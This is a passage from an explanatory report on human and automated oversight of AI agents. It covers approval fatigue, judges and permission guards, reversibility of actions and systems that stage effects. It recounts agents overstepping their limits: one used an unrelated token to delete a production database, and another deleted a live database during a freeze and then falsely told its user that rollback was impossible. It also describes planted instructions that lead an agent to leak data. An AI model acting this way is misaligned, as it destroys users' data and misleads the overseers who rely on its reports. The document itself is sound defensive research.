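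The testers also did worse later in a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people and don't show how any one person's attention changed over time.

Anthropic makes the judge, and the comparison favors its product. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have cared less than a developer would, or known too little about the system to recognize the danger. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused, so readers can't weigh the dangerous commands each side caught against the harmless ones it blocked. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes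 about AI security, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the judge would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through the prompts by reflex.

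A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of requests. That is a higher rate than among Claude Code's users, yet the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. People also have more to disagree with in plans than in commands. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents, for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% cited misunderstood tasks and only 34% cited risky or destructive commands.

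The settings people choose are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looked routine, for example, although the script could contain anything.

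### Manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

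These groups may not be comparable. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic describes no attempt to match the sessions by task or user. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, so users who follow that advice do some of their riskiest work with manual approval. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give the agent more opportunities to do harm and make auto mode look worse than it is.

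The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 6 harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 automatic ones, 6% of the flagged manual sessions are harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones, even though the modes are equally safe.

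A session with manual approval can also include commands that nobody reviewed, because the user's own rules let matching commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. The comparison therefore tests two products as people use them, and some of the difference may not come from human judgment. The 1,053-tester study is better evidence about human judgment because both sides judged the same commands.

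### Does attention wear off?

Independent researchers have found signs of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents proposed. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study didn't measure code quality, so the rise in approvals could be a reasonable response to better code from the agents.

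Some developers review an agent's code more carefully than its permission prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. This included 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much developers used agents.

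Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed another group of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. These answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are.

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's task, for example by reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. Their job was probably easier than reviewing an agent's shell commands for hours,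 because the simulated day was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests went beyond the task.

Fewer prompts didn't help in that study. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked about every action. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under the rules, while participants approved 133. Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough if the remaining ones don't help the reviewer recognize a problem.

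### Asking less and showing more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that a guard can become less safe by asking for approval more often. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a session has 200 calls, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous calls during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A guard that asks about every call has a 0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5% = 8% chance of stopping the dangerous one. A guard that asks only about the ten calls it considers riskiest, and includes the dangerous one 60% of the time, has a 0.6 × 17% ≈ 10% chance. Neither result is good, but the second guard does slightly better with a twentieth of the prompts.

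The timing of the questions also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.54% faster with checks at calculated points during a task than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the checks during the task. The study did not measure how often people stopped a harmful action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what an approval prompt should contain. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to object. Eighty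 volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

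The last version quotes the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement but has to judge them without a verdict from the software.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organizing it is less certain, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. A reviewer on the fiftieth routine prompt of the day might not read the summary at all.

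A prompt that takes 33 seconds is practical only if it appears rarely. In an example Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's own use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. At 33 seconds each, reading them would take about 6.6 hours. The automatic reviewer denied seven of the 720, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of those. The other three reached the user, who could read them in under two minutes.

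### Human review at its strongest

A human reviewer is most useful when prompts are rare, mistakes would be serious, and the reviewer knows the system well enough to see what a command would do. Such a reviewer may have information that the judge never receives. In the tests with 128 ambiguous maintenance tasks, auto mode's judge often couldn't identify the owner of the computing job the agent was about to cancel. The owner would probably recognize the job at once.

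Some engineers already work this way. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when a session touches production systems and checking each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each comment himself when the agent examines a colleague's code. Anthropic published these accounts as customer stories, and they contain no error rates. They are consistent with a survey by Wu and colleagues, however, in which 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

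The 1,053-tester study doesn't refute this case, because its testers had many prompts and no project of their own to protect. But it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed a compromised agent deceiving them, and that technical experts were sometimes more susceptible.

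### How many clean approvals are enough?

A guard can also prompt people less often by learning from earlier approvals. OATS, the rule-based guard from Taneja and Weber, counts approvals separately for each kind of action on each resource, such as edits to documentation in one repository. Once a person has approved enough of these actions in a row, OATS stops prompting for them. A rejection resets the count to zero.

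To decide how many are enough, let e be the highest failure rate that the operator will tolerate, where a failure is an action the reviewer should reject. If actions are independent, an agent with failure rate e gets through N of them without a failure with probability (1 − e)^N. Taneja and Weber choose N so that this probability is 5%:

(1 − e)^N = 0.05

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For a tolerance of 5%, this gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 approvals in a row. Solving the same equation for e with N = 10 gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259. Ten clean approvals therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent fails at most 25.9% of the time. This is an upper limit, not a forecast for the next action. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a failure on the eleventh action would be 1 in 12.

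| Tolerated failure rate | Kinds of action, as the authors propose | Approvals in a row | Average number of reviews to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reads, documentation, tests | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | General shell commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Business logic, dependencies, merges | 149 | 965 |

The last column assumes that the agent fails exactly as often as the operator tolerates and that each rejection restarts the count. OATS doesn't yet apply these thresholds. It ships with a threshold of ten for every kind of action it can automate, as Taneja and Weber admit.

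The last column also shows a problem with the restarts. The 95% confidence applies to a single run of N actions, but an agent that fails can try again any number of times. With a threshold of ten, an agent that fails a quarter of the time would get ten approvals in a row after about 67 reviews on average, even with a perfect reviewer.

Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure. Establishing a rate that low would take 598 approvals in a row.

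### A record made under review

Taneja and Weber concede a more basic flaw, which is that the record shows how the agent did under human review, while the operator needs to know how it will do without it. A person approved every action in a clean run. If a shop's supervisor has been catching bad refunds, the clean run is partly the result of the supervisor's review, which the guard is about to remove. They know of no way to correct for this from the record alone.

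An inattentive reviewer also makes the approval record misleading. Suppose a reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Then 59 approvals in a row show that the rejection rate is probably below 5%, but the agent's true failure rate could be as high as 0.05 / 0.136, or about 37%. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A guard that only counts approvals might therefore stop asking for review because the reviewer approved requests without reading them.

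Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. Before relying on its reviewers' approvals, a company could also insert an occasional fake dangerous prompt, as Anthropic did, to estimate how much the reviewers catch.

### Interruptions under three policies

Taneja and Weber calculated how many of the 170 interruptions in their trial with 53 skills would remain under three policies.

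| Operator's policy | Interruptions left | Per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 170 | 3.2 |
| Let reads, documentation, tests and ordinary shell commands run | 25 | 0.5 |
| Let everything run that OATS can automate | 25 | 0.5 |

The second and third policies give the same result because general shell commands were the only actions in this trial that OATS can automate. The remaining 25 interruptions all belong to the 13 classes that always need approval. An operator who wanted to earn the reduction through clean approvals would need 392 reviews on average at the 5% tolerance. At the trial's rate, the agent would have to install about 143 skills to collect that many.

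Automatically approving general shell commands removes 85% of the interruptions, but that class also includes whatever OATS fails to recognize, such as a download split into harmless-looking steps. A person reviewing the class has some chance of noticing such commands, which run unchecked if approval is automatic.

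## Which actions can be undone

An operator who lets an agent act without review relies on being able to reverse its mistakes. Whether a mistake can be reversed depends mostly on the system the agent changed. A guard can request a rollback, but the rollback works only if the earlier state was saved.

Whether an agent's action can be undone can depend on the service that receives the request. Railway, which hosts websites and databases, keeps customers' data on virtual disks called volumes. Until late April 2026, customers could undo a volume's deletion, within 48 hours, only if it was made in Railway's web dashboard. Deletions made through its API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. An agent could send the same API request past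 the same guard before and after that change, and only the later deletion would be reversible.

### The agent's state and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's own state from the state of the world. The agent's own state is its conversation and the information it has collected. The harness can always reset this by cutting the conversation back to an earlier point, although it can't recover the time and computing power already used. The state of the world is everything outside the agent that its actions have changed, and only some of that can be restored.

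In the shop, the harness could delete the part of the conversation in which the agent refunded 4,000 euros for a 40-euro lamp, but the customer would still have the money. Resetting only the agent could make things worse, because without a record of the refund, the agent may issue it again.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world.

| Class | What it means | Their examples |
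|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating and deleting a file, setting and unsetting a flag |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Correcting a sent email, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

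("Idempotent" usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, so deleting a file twice would count. Zhai and colleagues use it more narrowly.)

Deletion appears in two of these classes. Deleting a file exactly undoes its creation, but restoring a deleted file requires a saved copy of its contents. Classifying a deletion therefore requires knowing what the system keeps.

The paper's main argument is that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". If a user changes their mind after a compensable action, someone has to pay for the remedy. If the action was irreversible, the agent may be unable to fully meet the new request. A better model or planner can't change this once the action has run. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it makes the claim precise without adding evidence for it. In practice, developers can reduce these problems only by changing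 the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools.

Of the shop's four tools, the order lookup counts as reversible, while refunds and email don't. If the customer database keeps old versions, editing records also counts and ρ is 0.5. If it overwrites them, ρ drops to 0.25, even though the agent and the guard are the same. Zhai and colleagues use ρ to infer how many irreversible actions an agent will take, but because ρ is a share of tools and not of calls, this works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent that mostly looks up orders will take far fewer irreversible actions than ρ implies.

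Researchers disagree about which actions count as reversible. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, calls an effect reversible only if the runtime can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. By that definition a sent email is irreversible, whereas Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable. Metere's test suits a guard that has to act alone, but it would classify a deletion as irreversible even if the hosting company could undo it on request.

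A runtime has even less control over other companies' apps. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which supervises an agent that works through the screens of ordinary apps. TaskVM's checkpoints can't reset those apps, so it has to reverse changes with the same clicks and typing a person would use. It restored the protected data in four of six trials, while two comparison agents without a restore function restored it in none of eight.

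### What different systems keep

**Files under version control.** Git, the usual version-control system for code, keeps every committed version of a file, and restoring one takes a single command. Git can't restore uncommitted changes or files it never tracked. A force push can replace the history on the server, though other developers' machines often still have the old version. If faulty code has gone live, restoring the file doesn't repair any damage the code did to customers' data.

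Ordinary files have no history unless a program creates one. Metere describes a runtime that holds file changes in a memory buffer and then either commits or discards them. The runtime counts a write as reversible only if it goes through this buffer. It can classify the write without inspecting the disk because it chose the route. But a script that the agent starts from a shell command may write to the disk directly. A backup would cover that case too, but it could only restore files to their state at the time of the backup.

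**Databases.** A database can group changes into a transaction and discard them all without lasting effects, as long as it hasn't made them permanent. After that, undoing them requires a record of earlier data. Point-in-time recovery uses such a record to restore the database to a chosen moment. Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, lists seven days of this history for live databases on one of its paid plans in *Data recovery*. It also offers daily snapshots, which cost less but provide fewer moments to return to.

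Restoring a database can also erase valid data. If the shop's agent damages customer records at 14:00 and someone notices at 17:00, returning the whole database to 13:59 removes three hours of orders. It is often better to restore the old state as a separate copy and use it to repair only the damaged records. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, can create such a copy quickly because the copy shares all unchanged data with the original.

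Many cloud storage providers keep deleted data for a limited time, which they call soft deletion. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, its storage service does this for seven days by default. Customers can change the period for each storage container, so an agent with permission to change settings might turn the protection off before deleting data.

**Payments.** A refund offsets a charge, but both stay in the books. If a shop charges a customer by mistake, it can return the money, though it may have to pay a fee and may annoy the customer. A mistaken refund is harder to fix because the shop needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back. Metere lists blockchain payments as irreversible, and there is usually no bank to step in.

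**Email.** Deleting a received email is usually reversible, because most mail services move it to a trash folder first. A sent email is on a server the sender doesn't control. The sender can easily send a correction, but the recipient may already have read the first message and acted on it.

### Why disclosure is permanent

Deleting published data removes a copy but not what people have learned from it. Suppose the shop's agent emails the customer list to an outside address. The recipient may promise to delete the file, but the shop can't check whether other copies exist, and deleting the file won't make the recipient forget the names they have read.

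If an agent deletes data, one complete copy anywhere may be enough to recover everything, but a leak can't be undone if even one copy remains in the wrong hands.

If a password or an access key leaks, the company can make it useless by revoking it, though it still has to find out what anyone did with it in the meantime. Leaked medical records can't be made useless this way, because the company can't change a customer's medical history.

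Actions classed as changing nothing can also disclose data. Zhai and colleagues put fetching a web page in this class, but an agent can include confidential data in the web address it requests, which sends that data to whoever runs the site. A guard that treats every read as harmless would miss this disclosure.

### Four conditions for an undo

Apart from disclosures, an agent's action can be undone cleanly if four conditions hold:

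- A system kept the earlier state, or enough information to rebuild it.
- The agent couldn't destroy that state along with the original.
- The guard or person attempting the undo has the right to restore it.
- Nobody has built on the change since.

It is easy to overlook who has permission to undo an action. In the Railway forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the company's support bot directs a customer to a restoration link, which Railway emails to the workspace's administrators after a deletion. A guard with only the agent's access might detect the deletion within seconds but be unable to reverse it.

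If people have built on a change the agent made, restoring the old state may still be possible, but someone then has to preserve or redo the later work.

### PocketOS: one request to Railway

A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database lists the date as April 24, 2026.

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a Railway volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. When asked about this afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

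PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and he spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while drivers arrived to collect their cars.

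Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when Cooper stepped in, about two days after the deletion (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also stores disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used.

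PocketOS couldn't have counted on Railway reversing the deletion. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the API and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A guard would therefore have been right to treat the deletion as irreversible.

### Replit: a rollback that worked after all

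In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*, which summarizes a report in The Register, quotes the agent's claim to have "destroyed all database versions". But the same summary confirms that the rollback function worked, and Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes.

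Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from production ones and improving the rollback system. The separation keeps an agent's experiments away from live data, but it also gives each database its own recovery procedure. Replit's documentation now warns that rolling back an app leaves its database unchanged by default and never restores the production database automatically.

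The four conditions explain why one recovery was harder than the other.

| Condition | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier state existed | Yes, at Railway | Yes, on Replit's platform |
| The agent couldn't destroy it | True of at least one copy, but the customer could no longer see the recent backups | True, although the agent claimed otherwise |
| The customer could restore it | No, only Railway could | Yes |
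| Nobody had built on the change | No, the rental companies were already working from an old backup | Probably, since a freeze was in force |

The situation in the last row probably made extra work for PocketOS. The recovered database would have lacked any bookings the rental companies entered after the deletion, so someone would have had to merge the two versions.

In both cases, the first answer about recovery was too pessimistic. An agent may not know what history a platform keeps, so its claim that data is lost or safe is poor evidence. Deletion is still risky, since both recoveries were lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which months of work were reportedly lost.

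### The 0.8% figure

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that agents made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified each call separately, using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

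This method can measure only how an action looks, because Claude could read the request but usually couldn't inspect the system that received it. The PocketOS request would have looked the same after Railway introduced its delay. The figure also depends on the definition, since Zhai and colleagues would put Anthropic's own example in a milder class. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff couldn't read the sampled calls because of privacy rules. Some of those calls were probably tests with no real effect.

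The average is also a poor guide to any particular agent. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one task can involve hundreds of file edits. When the shop's support agent handles a lost parcel, at least one of its three calls, the email to the customer, is irreversible by Anthropic's standard.

Even a share of 0.8% can account for most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls and 1% of them are mistakes, whether or not they are reversible. Suppose also that undoing a reversible mistake costs 1 euro and an irreversible mistake costs 1,000 euros. The expected losses are:

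- Reversible calls: 992 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 10 euros
- Irreversible calls: 8 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 80 euros

The irreversible calls then cause 89% of the expected loss. If reversible and irreversible calls have the same error rate, the irreversible ones cause more than half of the expected loss whenever an irreversible mistake costs over 124 times as much as a reversible one (0.992 / 0.008). A leaked customer list could easily cost that much more than a bad file edit, but an unnecessary confirmation email wouldn't.

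Reversible mistakes can still cause harm if they are undone late. PocketOS recovered its data, but only after its customers had spent a Saturday renting out cars without their booking records.

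## Holding an effect back until it is safe to release

An irreversible effect does no harm as long as it hasn't left the company's systems. The runtime can therefore hold back an email or a payment while the agent keeps working, and release it only when the rest of the task has succeeded. Unlike a pause, this doesn't interrupt the agent or require a person to decide. Suppose the shop's support agent writes to a customer that a new lamp is on its way, and then finds that the lamp is out of stock. If the email hasn't been sent yet, the runtime can delete it.

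### One booking, three kinds of effect

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a prototype that holds effects back in this way. Each tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that names the records a call touches and puts its effect into one of three classes:

- **Reversible**, such as a database change or a refundable booking. The tool runs at once, and the agent gets the real result.
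- **Bufferable**, such as writing a local file. Atomix stores the change and carries it out later.
- **Irreversible**, such as an email or a bank transfer. Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued.

In the team's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then sends a confirmation email.

1. The agent calls the three reservation tools. Their effects are reversible, so the tools run and return real confirmations.
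2. The agent calls the email tool. Atomix keeps the message and returns a placeholder reply.
3. Once every call has returned, the harness closes the set of effects, which Atomix calls a transaction. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix cancels the whole transaction.
4. Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same reservations is unfinished and that the data the agent read is still current. Developers can add a check of their own here.
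5. If the transaction passes, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final.
6. If something fails, Atomix deletes the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order. Cancelling the hotel costs a fee, which Atomix can't recover.

### Waiting for earlier work

Step 4 matters when several agents share the same records. Atomix numbers transactions in order and releases transaction T only if

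frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T),

where R(T) is the set of records that T read or would change, and e(T) is T's number. The frontier of a record r shows how far work on it has progressed. The harness raises it to a given number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches r has finished.

Suppose one agent cancels an order in transaction 7, while a second agent changes the delivery address on the same order and emails the customer about it in transaction 8. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7. Once transaction 7 finishes, the order is no longer as the second agent saw it, so Atomix discards the unsent email, reverses the address change and restarts transaction 8 with the current data. A transaction on a different order doesn't have to wait.

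The team simulated four agents that tried to cancel or change the same orders. Locking an order during each call still left an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, because one agent could change an order while another was planning. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. Removing only its check for outdated data brought the average back to 4.9.

That check compares version numbers, so any change to a record counts as a conflict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this is too strict. An audit note and a failed validation both raise a dataset's version number, but only the failed validation could make the data unsafe to use. Atomix would start again in both cases, which is safe but wastes work.

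### When tool calls fail

Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 carry out customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while they made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before they ran, and others took effect without returning a result. They counted a task as ending cleanly if it succeeded and left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | Faults in 10% of calls (30 tasks) | Faults in 30% of calls (30 tasks) |
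|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint and replay: restore the saved state of the run and repeat the calls | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six others, including no protection | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

At the highest fault rate, Atomix and checkpoint-and-replay differed by one task, 17 against 16. They were also statistically tied in a larger test of 114 runs with faults in 10% of calls.

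Atomix's lead over the other methods is large, but it depends on how the faults occur. When faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12% of calls, Atomix ended 67% of tasks cleanly, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection. Bursts produce fewer separate incidents per task, so even simple methods have fewer chances to fail. The lead was also smaller on two other benchmarks, for web browsing and desktop use. With faults in 30% of calls, Atomix reached 57% and 37% on these, compared with 48% and 32% for a method that combines locks, a log and rollback. The team tested its own versions of all the competing methods, not finished products.

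### 500 emails that should not go out

Holding effects back makes a clearer difference when one of them is irreversible. In another test, a workflow prepared an email and then had to be abandoned for one of five reasons: a tool failed, the runtime chose a different plan, the data went out of date, a final check rejected the work, or a call timed out. The team ran 100 attempts for each reason.

| Method | Emails sent wrongly, of 500 | Causes that led to a leak |
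|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | None |
| Two other methods that hold the email back | 0 | None |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 | Different plan, outdated data, timeout |
| Compensation alone | 400 | All except rejection by the final check |
| No protection | 500 | All |

Compensation alone can cancel a hotel booking, but it can't recall an email. Checkpoint and replay completed almost as many tasks as Atomix, but it resent emails here when it repeated calls. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have been sent, so Atomix didn't get its perfect score by blocking everything.

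Two other methods also had no leaks, which suggests that the benefit comes from holding the email back, not from the details of Atomix. However, they need about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix adds a negligible amount of computing time, about 7 microseconds per step.

### Checking the whole task before release

A task can finish without any technical failure and still be wrong. Atomix doesn't check whether content is correct, and in one test it released all 22 invalid transactions. The team then added its own check, which stopped all 22.

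Just before release is a good time for such a check, because the guard can examine all the effects together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea by keeping local changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and recording which results the agent used to produce each of them. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call is reasonable on its own, and the key may no longer appear word for word in the summary. Cordon can still trace the message back to the log and hold it.

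Running a command on a private copy also reveals effects that the command's text doesn't show. In one test case, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote access to the machine. Cordon found the change in the copy and discarded it.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows. With no defense, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Versions of existing defenses, such as rules for each tool and filters on outgoing text, stopped 14 in time and detected another 5 too late. Cordon stopped all 45, but the team designed both the workflows and the system, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Because every workflow was risky, the test didn't measure how often Cordon stops harmless work. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other).

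The risky workflows took 25.6 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every held effect. They took 23.6 seconds when Cordon rejected the risky effects, because rejection ended some runs early.

### Staging changes to files

File changes are the easiest effects to hold back, because the operating system can show a program a modified version of a file while leaving the original unchanged. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, describes a system from Brown University and several partners that does this for any command. The user types `ef` before the command, which then runs against the real files while Ef redirects its writes and deletions to a temporary folder. The user can then inspect the changes and apply all, some or none of them.

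One of their examples is a command that a language model wrote to delete the folder containing a script. If the user starts it from certain locations, the command fails to find that folder and deletes everything the user has permission to delete. With Ef, the user sees a list of the files that would be deleted, including family photos, and can discard the changes.

A second command can run on top of changes that the user hasn't applied yet, so an agent could compile and test a program before any of the new files reach the real folder. Shell scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as they normally would, and the worst case, a series of very short copy commands, took 8.3 times as long. Most of the added time comes from starting and closing the temporary layer, which takes a fixed amount of time, and from tracing file access.

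Ef can cut off a command's network access, but it stages only files, not messages the command sends. The team also designed it to guard against accidents, not against code that tries to get around it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a similar system for programming agents. It shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. The paper reports a test on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. Without it, the damage went through in ten, and in the other one the agent asked the user first.

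In the remaining three tasks with YoloFS, the agent accepted the damage. In one, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent took this for normal behavior. The changes were still awaiting approval, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part in the test. Given how often people approve dangerous commands, some users would probably have accepted these changes too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so damage was easy to spot.

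Staging reduces the number of prompts because changes inside the project no longer need approval in advance. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 responses from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent reads files in sensitive places, because staging can't undo a disclosure.

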